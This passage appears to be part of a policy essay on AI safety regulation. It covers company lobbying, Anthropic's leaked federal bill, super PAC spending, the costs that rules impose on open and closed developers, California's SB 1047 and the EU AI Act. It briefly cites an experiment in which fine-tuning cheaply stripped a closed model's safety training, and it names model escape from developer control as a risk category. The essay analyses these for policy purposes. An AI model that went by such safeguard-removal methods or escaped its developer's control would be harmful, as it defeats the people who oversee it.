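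Stigler's explanation fits this case poorly, because the largest closed developers are on opposite sides. Anthropic could still be seeking an advantage over OpenAI and Google. It sells to businesses partly on its reputation for safety, so it might welcome published test results if it expects to do well in them. But the reviews would also slow Anthropic's own releases, and there is no obvious reason they would slow its rivals' more.

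OpenAI's position also suits its interests, since an annual check on a company's own guidelines is easier to pass than repeated tests by outsiders. Fowler reasonably argues that companies would struggle with different rules in every state, but states could make their rules uniform by copying either the Massachusetts proposal or the Illinois law. The need for uniformity therefore doesn't justify OpenAI's preference for the weaker of the two, and the argument about delays to defensive models supports it better.

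Beale (2026) reported in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* that the company's employees gave this money to candidates and political committees while legislators were considering the rules. AI donors spent far more on Congress, and employees can have their own reasons for giving.

The House passed its version of the economic development bill by 148 votes to 2, without any rules for advanced AI. Since 30 July, negotiators from both chambers have been trying to agree on a single text. They include Barry Finegold, the senator who sponsored the AI provisions. The bill will fail unless both chambers pass a final version by 5 January 2027, as Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. In early December the talks were still deadlocked, and the House's chief negotiator had warned that legislators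 might not finish all twelve bills then under negotiation.

### Anthropic's leaked federal bill

Anthropic's stance in Washington looked quite different. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

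*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill that would let only the Commerce Department suspend a model, and only with a federal court's approval. Independent evaluators would register with the department, check developers' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer could pay its own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws on public disclosure, incident reporting and third-party evaluation, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

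Safety campaigners compared Anthropic's draft with Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, objected that it set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expected such evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, chief lawyer at the campaign group Encode, said he was "viscerally angry".

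Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, went further, arguing that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model, because officials who can now try to act under other powers would have to leave the matter to the Commerce Department and a court. He also feared that if Congress passed a weak law, it would lose interest in AI safety and not pass a stronger one. That is plausible, because opportunities to pass legislation tend to be brief.

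Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had simply put ideas it had been promoting for months into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see what a bill might look like. He said the draft had gone to a small number of offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that a draft bill need not contain a company's ideal policy, but thought the text showed which compromises Anthropic was willing to make. The company admitted that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

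The Massachusetts proposal is a state rule on third-party evaluation, so Anthropic's federal bill, as drafted, might have overridden the provision that Anthropic had called the strongest in the country. There is no contradiction in wanting strict state rules until a federal law replaces them. But a company whose main aim was strict regulation would presumably want the federal law to be at least as strict.

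None of the three economic explanations quite anticipated this. Yandle's theory predicts that the Baptists will support the bootleggers' rule, but here they attacked it. The draft also offered little to a company hoping to exclude competitors, since it didn't require developers to have licences and supervised evaluators only lightly. It better fits the worry of the experts in Wei's study that companies would obtain weak regulation. In June, the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's models, Fable 5. A company with that experience has a commercial interest in making such orders difficult, but it may also want a court involved because it sincerely believes that officials should have to justify them to a judge.

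### How a mandatory testing plan became voluntary

The federal government had considered a much stricter system in May 2026. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, drafted a plan for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models, according to a letter from the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal that became public on 6 October. Under the plan, the government would have had 60 days to evaluate each model, and the developer could then have tested it with a limited group of users for another 75 days. Officials could have blocked a model that posed unacceptable risks. 李's Chinese news report, *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*, describes the letter.

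The senators, citing press reports, say executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected to the draft. The administration then made the system voluntary and reduced its scope. Next, Elon Musk and Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg reportedly raised concerns with Trump, and the testing period in the revised plan fell from 90 days to 30. Trump signed the plan in June as Executive Order 14409.

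Warren and Blumenthal gave the administration until 19 October to release its drafts, its correspondence with companies and the companies' answers to a 31-item questionnaire, and to say whether it had consulted independent evaluators, consumer groups or academics. Both senators want stricter regulation and belong to the opposition party, so they have reason to portray the episode unfavorably. The order of events also doesn't prove that the companies' objections caused the changes, because an administration that disliked regulation might have weakened the plan anyway.

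If the senators' account is right, Anthropic was among the companies that objected to a long government review before release, which is the sort of rule Sacks accuses it of wanting. That would weaken the simplest version of the capture charge, but it would also cast doubt on Anthropic's claim to favour tough rules. The details of the objection matter, because Anthropic could support compulsory testing while asking for a shorter review or clearer criteria, but not while asking for a voluntary system. The companies' questionnaire answers might show what it asked for.

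The senators also criticised the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a later set of voluntary commitments. They cited reports that Zuckerberg played a central part in it and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, recruited other companies. Trump called the accord morally binding. Companies with quite different business models agreed to it, perhaps because they all risk little by making a promise without penalties.

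### Money in the 2026 elections

AI donors also tried to influence who would write the rules. They gave mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of these committees, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state rules. Public First, a rival network that supports stronger safeguards, followed a few months later.

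Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $25 million each. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. The Brockmans' donations are not OpenAI's, so headlines about "OpenAI-backed" committees are somewhat misleading. But Brockman was funding a campaign against state AI laws while OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national standards. These positions are compatible if the aim is to replace many state laws with one federal law, but harder to reconcile if Congress passes nothing.

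Amodei gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that none of it went towards elections. Such a condition has limited force, because a gift that covers an organisation's other expenses can free up money for campaigning.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including more than $21 million on the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One of the candidates, Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour. Bores lost in June, but Leading the Future did not clearly gain an ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said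 afterwards that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

AI committees were more cautious in the general election. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge calculated from federal filings and independent race ratings. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. The network also passed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A campaign finance watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

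Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. This was the group's largest bet on a competitive general election race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

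Public First had lost its own most expensive contest, in New York, and most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of their success to anger over data centres. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. The results are poor evidence of what voters want from AI safety law, because someone who votes against a data centre may be worried about electricity bills and have no opinion on whether to test models for catastrophic risks.

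A committee's win rate is an even worse guide to its influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examined the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee on which the AI networks modelled themselves. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 92% of its races. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Donations to safe candidates may still buy access or goodwill. But a committee probably benefits more from hostile legislators' fear that it can unseat them, and that fear is harder to sustain after it loses expensive races.

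By October, OpenAI's Sam Altman had concluded that AI money in politics was not working. This roughly fits Culpepper's research on quiet politics. If Warren and Blumenthal are right, private lobbying led the White House to revise a technical testing plan, but tens of millions of dollars achieved little in public contests over an issue that voters had begun to notice.

### The case that Anthropic is seeking capture

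Sacks renewed his accusation in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker appeared on the podcast Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". According to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Sacks replied that Amodei had not personally denied making the remark. Because the remark is second-hand at best, the case against Anthropic is stronger without it.

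Sacks's more substantial argument is that a federal AI agency would work like the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He says models would wait in line for approval while Chinese developers carried on without the same constraints. A delay of several months would hurt a small company with one product more than a large company with many, and large companies can more easily afford the lawyers and test engineers that approval requires.

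Investors in open models can also argue that Anthropic stands to gain even if it has no hidden motive. Amodei considers open-weight models harder to keep safe because their developers lose control of them. Legislators who accept this will tend to write rules that assume a developer keeps control, and only closed developers do. Exemptions for small firms may help start-ups, but Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba, which all publish open models, are far too large to qualify. These three are also better placed than most start-ups to take customers from Anthropic.

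OpenAI and Anthropic agree more about open models than about AI rules in Massachusetts. Axios reported that both companies have warned policymakers in Washington about the risks of powerful open-weight models. OpenAI has also complained about distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Advocates of open models fear that a crackdown on distillation could catch models made without it. Stigler's explanation looks much better here, since the leading sellers of closed models both want more scrutiny of the main substitute. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that progress in Chinese open models was an argument against openness.

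### The replies

Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to write rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Besides laws with a revenue exemption, like SB 53, Anthropic has supported proposals that exempt developers who spend little on training or whose models are less capable. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but a weaker one to the argument about large open developers. Amodei also says he favours rules that "leave room for open-weights models", but a revenue threshold alone can't guarantee that. Whether SB 53 and similar laws leave room depends on the exact duties they impose.

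Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they must all follow safety and labour rules. He concedes that large chains probably find compliance easier, but argues that customers are still better off with food safety laws than without them. The example shows that regulated markets can stay competitive, but it is weaker evidence about frontier models, because opening a restaurant costs very little compared with training a leading AI model. Training costs already limit the number of competitors, so an extra testing requirement might matter less than Sacks fears, or it might deter one of the few companies that could still afford to enter.

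Anthropic can also point to rules that would bind it. Under the Massachusetts proposal, its best models would be reviewed every four months and the results published. By Salop and Scheffman's reasoning, Anthropic could still have a competitive motive, but a critic who suspects one should be able to explain how the same reviews would cost OpenAI or an open developer more than Anthropic. Sacks has offered such an explanation for small companies, but the Massachusetts proposal mostly leaves them out because it covers only the leading developers.

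Some of the accusers also have financial interests. Andreessen Horowitz led a large investment in Mistral in 2023. Nvidia, which signed the July 2026 letter defending open weights, sells chips to the people who run open models. Venture capitalists in general benefit when the start-ups they fund can build on cheap models from many suppliers. These interests don't make the capture argument wrong, just as Anthropic's interests don't make its warnings wrong.

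### Telling sincere lobbying from strategic lobbying

The most useful evidence would come from a proposal on which a company's stated beliefs and its commercial interests conflict. Suppose legislators offered to keep a strict testing rule for closed developers but exempt open models. A company that wanted testing for its own sake might regret the exemption but would still prefer the rule to having none. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would lose interest, since the rule would burden only closed developers, including itself. This test is imperfect, because a company that sincerely believes open models are the greatest danger could also reject the exemption.

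Private documents are better evidence than speeches, because a company has less reason to posture when it doesn't expect the public to read what it writes. Anthropic's leaked bill counts against the company, since the text was milder than Anthropic's public reputation would suggest. The records that Warren and Blumenthal requested would allow the same comparison for Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI.

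A company's voluntary actions also matter. After the leak, Calvin published a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought contradicted its warnings, including its use of Claude to speed up AI research and its February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's response, which listed steps that he said had cost Anthropic money. These included delaying the model Mythos, filtering requests that might help someone build a biological weapon, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. Amodei also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed.

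Some items on Amodei's list are more convincing than others. Strict filters annoy paying customers, and Anthropic's rivals gain if those customers leave. Delaying a model gives competitors time to catch up. Anthropic's support for export controls is harder to interpret. It has strained the company's relations with powerful people in the industry, but the controls also deprive Chinese developers of chips, and those developers make most of the leading open models. Of the policies Anthropic supports, this one most clearly raises its rivals' costs. The company may support the controls because it fears what the Chinese government would do with advanced AI, but they would still hold back Moonshot and DeepSeek.

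Mowshowitz accepts that many of these steps were expensive and doubts that any were secret schemes, though he suspects that other considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases. That seems about right. The record fits a company that will give up some revenue for safety but resists giving the government a broad power to stop its models, rather than one that wants the heaviest possible regulation for everyone.

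A sincere proposal can still favour its author. People who write rules tend to start from methods they know, so a developer that already tests its models in a particular way will probably propose that others do the same. It has already paid to build those tests, and its competitors haven't. A company will also notice flaws sooner in a rule that would disrupt its own business than in one that would disrupt somebody else's.

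Sometimes a person's business decisions and policy positions come from the same belief. Amodei thinks that a developer should be able to withdraw a dangerous model. If he is right, it makes sense for Anthropic to keep its weights private and for legislators to worry about developers who release theirs. An advocate of open models who thinks concentrated control is the greater danger can just as consistently invest in Mistral and oppose licensing. Both people's lobbying will match their financial interests, even if money had no influence on their beliefs. Legislators can rarely establish whether the belief or the financial interest came first, but they can find out what a proposed rule requires and how much each kind of developer would have to spend to comply.

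## Why can the same rule cost open and closed developers different amounts?

Developers can meet some legal duties by spending money, then carry on much as before. Other duties require control over a model after release, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) warned that rules can place "asymmetric compliance burdens" on open developers without mentioning them. Fixed compliance costs weigh most on small firms, whether open or closed, while duties to control a released model weigh most on open developers of any size.

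### Duties a developer can pay to meet

A published safety plan explains how a developer tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Writing one takes time and legal advice but doesn't require control over how people use the model, so the cost is similar for open and closed developers. But an open developer has to think harder about what strangers may do to the model after release, while a closed developer can leave more for later because it can change its service if something goes wrong.

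Testing before release can cost an open developer more than a closed one. A closed developer can test its model with the filters it will ship with. Anyone can remove the filters from an open model, so its developer should also test versions that its own staff have fine-tuned to misbehave. Selling access through an API for a few months before publishing the weights would reveal some problems while the developer could still fix them, but would delay the release.

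The fee for an independent audit depends more on the model's complexity than on the developer's revenue, so it is a greater burden on a small firm. A closed developer that updates its model every few weeks may need more auditing than an open developer that publishes a model and doesn't update it.

The cost of reporting incidents depends on how the rule is worded. If developers must report only the incidents they learn of, open developers will have little to report, because they see little of how people use their models. Closed developers have records of their customers' requests, so they will learn of far more incidents. But a rule that requires developers to look for incidents in effect requires them to monitor users.

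Protecting weights from theft costs closed developers more because they have to guard them for as long as the weights are valuable, while open developers have to guard them only until release. This saving does not show that open models are safer. De Gregorio (2025) points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that commitments to secure unreleased weights do nothing about the risks of weights that are already public.

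Requiring developers to disclose training data could also favour open developers that already publish theirs. Bommasani and colleagues note that publishing data invites copyright lawsuits that a more secretive rival can avoid, and a disclosure rule would remove that rival's advantage. But most open-weight developers also keep their data secret, so the rule would expose them to the same legal risk.

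### Duties that require control after release

Closed developers already screen requests, so a duty to monitor users mostly means more staff and better software. An open developer can't see how people use its model on their own servers, though Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the developer could arrange some monitoring with hosting companies. A law could also place the duty on the hosts, but it would miss anyone who runs the model privately.

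A closed developer that withdraws a model loses sales and goodwill, but the withdrawal is technically easy. An open developer can shut down only the copies it controls, so it cannot obey an order to shut down every copy.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets software recognise a model's output as machine-made. A closed developer can add one on its own servers. An open developer can include one in its release, but Bommasani and colleagues found that text watermarks don't survive changes to the model such as fine-tuning. De Gregorio would place the duty to watermark on the finished application instead of the model. Honest businesses could then comply while using open models, but a fraudster would build an application without the watermark.

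Liability for modified versions may be the most expensive duty. A closed developer that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's training examples and cut off anyone who misuses the result, whereas an open developer would be liable for the actions of people it has never heard of. AI as Normal Technology's *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* describes liability for later harms, along with rules on tracing the origin of content, as a "de facto ban" on open models. That seems right if developers must pay for any harm however careful they have been, because an open developer could hardly estimate its exposure. If developers are liable only for carelessness, an open developer can reduce its exposure by testing well, though it still has to guess what a court will consider careful enough.

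### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a closed firm has revenue of $5 billion a year and an open firm has $50 million. Legislators consider three rules. The first requires plans, tests and audits that cost each firm $10 million a year. The second has the same requirements but exempts firms with revenue below $500 million, the figure in California's SB 53. The third drops those requirements and the exemption, and instead requires every developer to be able to withdraw a model completely within a day of an official order. The firms' revenues and costs are invented.

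| Rule | Closed firm | Open firm | Firm the rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million cost for everyone | Pays 0.2% of revenue | Pays 20% of revenue | Closed |
| Same cost, small firms exempt | Pays 0.2% of revenue | Pays nothing | Open, slightly |
| Withdrawal on order | Spends perhaps $1 million on staff and drills | Cannot comply once it has published a model | Closed, by a long way |

The open firm's advantage under the exemption is tiny. If the closed firm passed the whole cost on to its customers, someone paying $1,000 a month would pay $2 more, and hardly anyone would change models over that. Delay could matter much more. Open models are about four months behind, so a rule that delayed only the closed firm's releases by three months would remove most of its lead.

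The open firm in this example is deliberately small. An open developer the size of Alibaba would get no exemption. A closed start-up with $50 million in revenue would struggle to pay the $10 million bill, as the open firm does. Of the three rules, only the withdrawal duty depends on whether a firm publishes its weights.

Even so, fixed costs can be harder on an open developer than on a closed one with equally popular models. If customers spent $1 billion a year on an open model and its developer received 8% of that, as Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek, the developer would have $80 million to pay the $10 million from. A closed developer selling directly to customers would have the whole $1 billion. The open developer also couldn't easily raise prices to cover the bill, because hosts that hadn't paid for tests would undercut it.

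### What Europe's privacy law did to small firms

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides some evidence about the effects of a costly rule that applies to almost everyone. It restricts how organisations use the personal data of people in the EU, and regulators began enforcing it in May 2018.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, compares the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after enforcement of the GDPR began. These suppliers provide services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Within a week, websites' use of them for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted among advertising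 suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

Christian Peukert, Stefan Bechtold and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022). They followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect until six months after. Suppliers in general lost business, but Google lost relatively less, so its market share grew. Even websites the law didn't cover cut back on suppliers.

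The effect on mobile apps looks larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. Their economic model of the app market suggested that the law would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run, not counting the value of better privacy.

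These studies mainly compare outcomes over time, so other changes in the same months could account for part of the results. This is a particular problem for the app study, because the GDPR applied to apps across Google's store at once and Google regularly removes apps for its own reasons. Both website studies show a rise in concentration, but the rebound in the first suggests that measurements taken soon after a law takes effect can exaggerate its lasting impact.

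The GDPR applies to small firms as well as large ones, so its history is most relevant to the first rule in the invented example. That history is a poor guide to AI laws that cover only a few of the largest developers. It also can't show what happens when a firm has no way to comply, because most app makers could have met the GDPR's requirements by spending enough money.

A website can get into trouble for sharing data with an unreliable supplier, so it has a reason to prefer a large and familiar one. A bank choosing an AI supplier might reason the same way. That would help Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would also help Microsoft or Amazon sell access to an open model. Privacy law could even encourage the bank to run an open model on its own machines, because it would then not be sharing data with an outside supplier.

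### A mathematical model of rules that reward openness

Legislators can base an exemption on openness instead of revenue. The EU's AI Act, for instance, exempts some open-source models from documentation duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to model how a developer might respond to such an exemption.

The game has two players. A "generalist" owns a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" can fine-tune it for a particular use, such as legal work. Before they play, a regulator announces an openness threshold, θ, and a penalty, p. The players bargain over how to divide the revenue from the finished product. The generalist then chooses how open to make its model, on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (everything public, with no restrictions on use), and pays the penalty if it chooses a level below θ. Finally,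 the specialist decides how much to improve the model.

When the generalist opens its model, it loses revenue because it can't charge for what it gives away, and it has to prepare the model for release. But it gains some reputation and saves the cost of running the model for customers. For the specialist, a more open model is cheaper to improve but more expensive to run.

Qiu and colleagues solve the game backwards. They calculate how much the specialist would improve the model at each level of openness, and then find the level that is best for the generalist given that response. The result is an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing its own choice. Faced with a choice between staying closed and opening just enough to reach the threshold, the generalist stays closed when

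p < θ(δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁)

Here α₀ is the model's performance before fine-tuning and α₁ is its performance afterwards. δ is the generalist's share of revenue from a closed model, ε measures the reputation the generalist gains from openness, and c is the cost of running the model. The expression in brackets is the lost revenue plus the cost of preparing a release, minus the gain in reputation and the saving on running costs.

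A stricter definition of openness can lead to less openness. Suppose, for illustration, that α₀ and α₁ are both 1, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and c is 0.05. The brackets then come to 1.35. With a threshold of 0.2, the generalist will open its model only if the penalty exceeds 0.27, so a penalty of 0.3 works. If the regulator raises the threshold to 0.3, the penalty has to exceed about 0.41, so the generalist keeps its model closed and pays the 0.3 penalty.

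The effect of a well-chosen rule depends on how good the model is to begin with. If the model is weak, the rule can benefit both players, because the specialist improves the model enough to increase their shared revenue. If the model is strong, the generalist could have earned a lot by keeping it closed, so the rule mostly transfers income to the specialist. If the threshold and penalty are too high, they can drive the generalist out of the market, and both players then earn nothing.

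A company with one of the best closed models may treat a modest penalty as a business expense. If the rule counts a model as open only when its training data is also published, an open-weight developer that keeps its data secret pays the same penalty as a closed one.

The game has only one generalist, so it can't be used to predict whether customers would switch developers. Qiu and colleagues list competition between several developers as future work. They also reduce openness to a single number and leave out the safety risks of releasing a powerful model. Most importantly, their penalty applies only to models that aren't open enough, whereas a withdrawal duty penalises models for being too open. Adding such a duty to the game would give the generalist another reason to stay closed.

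### The test case of California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, assess their models before release, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown".

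An early version of the bill defined a shutdown as stopping all copies and derivatives of a model on computers controlled by the original developer or by a company operating a computing cluster. It exempted models under standard licences that the developer hadn't negotiated individually, presumably to protect open releases. The California Chamber of Commerce found the exceptions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and argued that the shutdown duty would still impede open release.

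The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis from June, proposed a simpler definition. The committee wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because models wouldn't contain "an immutable kill switch". The new definition covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them, but it put no such limit on "a covered model". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text, added this limit by specifying a covered model "controlled by a developer". It also classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer had no duty to shut down a copy on a stranger's computer.

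Operators of large computing clusters had their own shutdown duty. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to cut off the resources the customer used to train or run models. Legislators thus moved part of the duty from developers to cloud companies, which had control that developers might lack.

Open developers still had reason to worry about two other provisions. The bill prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that killed many people or did $500 million in damage. It also required developers to take reasonable care to give the model and its derivatives appropriate safeguards. Legislators had limited the shutdown duty to derivatives under the developer's control, but they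 did not limit these two provisions in the same way.

In June, the committee had already doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across the wide range of changes that fine-tuning could make. The original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned version unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the threshold for training a new model. Yet OpenAI reported that its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

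Read literally, the final definition counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This might have reduced the problem, because it would have excluded the cheap modifications that critics feared most. It is unclear whether legislators intended this. Developers would still have had to test how modifications could make a model dangerous.

Opponents of California's SB 1047 thought it would gradually end open release of the best models. Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In a letter reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, a coalition conceded that the bill wouldn't ban any existing open model, but predicted a "phasing out" of open models near the frontier.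 Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that opponents also feared Meta would close its models to limit its liability, which would hurt start-ups that couldn't afford to train their own.

Wiener denied that the bill would effectively ban open releases and promised amendments to address these concerns. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* suggested that Meta might be able to comply only by keeping its weights private. It reported that some of the bill's supporters thought the bill should work that way, arguing that Meta shouldn't publish a model if it couldn't show that modified versions would be safe.

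SB 1047's penalties were substantial but not ruinous for a large company. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, which would be $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power. Later violations could cost 30%, and damages could be added to these penalties. Mowshowitz explains in *Guide to SB 1047* that without serious harm, the state could mostly just ask a court to order a careless developer to change course. Such an order works well against a closed developer at any time, but against an open developer only before release.

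Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it regulated models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He did not mention open models, so the veto did not settle the argument about them.

The amendments had already dealt with the objection that the shutdown duty was a kill switch for open models, though some critics were still raising it in September 2024. Their concern about derivatives was better founded. De Gregorio, writing after the veto, still thought the reasonable care standard would implicitly favour closed models. Whether that standard would have stopped Meta from publishing its models depends on how dangerous they turned out to be and how much legal risk the company would accept.

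### Do open models deserve heavier duties?

A rule that costs open developers more can be fair. If publishing a model exposes other people to a risk they didn't agree to, it makes sense for the developer to bear more of the cost of preventing harm. Treating open and closed developers alike would ignore the fact that only closed developers can correct a mistake after release.

The size of that difference varies with the kind of misuse. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed measuring "marginal risk", the harm that open models add to what people could already do with closed models or older technology. They assessed seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete on this point. In their own analysis, open models added little risk in finding software flaws automatically, because defenders could use the same tools. But they added considerable risk in creating fake sexual images of real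 people, and effective defences seemed hard to find.

Kapoor and colleagues' reassuring conclusion about cybersecurity is now old. They knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search for flaws with an open model. By 2025, the open model DeepSeek-R1 was scoring above 90% on a multiple-choice test of offensive cyber knowledge, which De Gregorio treats as a warning even though knowing about attacks is easier than carrying them out. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows what AI agents can do, and if open models are only months behind closed ones, people without OpenAI's safeguards may soon have similar agents. The break-in doesn't show that open models are the greater danger, because the attackers ran on closed models and the defenders used an open one.

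Bommasani and colleagues point out that the image generators used to make fake sexual images take far less computing power to train than large language models. A rule that applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations would therefore burden the developers of large open models without covering the generators used to make these images.

Closed models also have weaknesses that a rule against open release would not address. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to weaken the safety training of one of its closed models, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. OpenAI could at least improve its checks afterwards and close the offending accounts. Gomes also argues that restrictions push users towards unsupervised suppliers. His evidence includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160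 million worth of restricted chips. This is only indirect evidence about models, although weights are much easier to smuggle than chips.

In their August 2024 letter on SB 1047, Mozilla (2024) and two groups that work on open models, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, argued that responsibility should reflect each party's ability to cause or prevent harm. They were asking for lighter treatment, but the same principle can justify strict duties before release, when an open developer still has full control. A law could require the developer to test its model with the safeguards removed and keep the weights private if the model proves dangerous enough. De Gregorio similarly favours controls on specific dangerous abilities over restrictions on whole models. After release, the law could place duties on hosts and people who modify the model.

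Strict testing before release would cost an open developer more than a closed one, but the open developer could still publish any model that passed. A general duty to withdraw models on order would stop open developers from releasing even harmless models, because they can't recall weights once they publish them. A government could still reasonably impose that duty above some level of capability if evaluators might overlook a model's ability to help design a biological weapon, since nobody could undo the release.

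## What do current laws and bills require of open models?

Neither the European Union nor any American state forbids developers to publish a model's weights, but no major AI law exempts every open model. Developers can meet most of the duties in force by spending money. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, which are lighter for some open models than for closed ones. California and New York have narrower laws on catastrophic risk, and a similar federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is before Congress. The Trump administration also reviews new models under a voluntary scheme whose terms it has not published.

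### The EU's open-source exemption

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It counts a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language, images or video. The company that puts such a model on the EU market, known as its provider, must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

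Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. They don't have to give documentation to businesses that build on the model or to regulators who ask for it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). They also don't need a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data.

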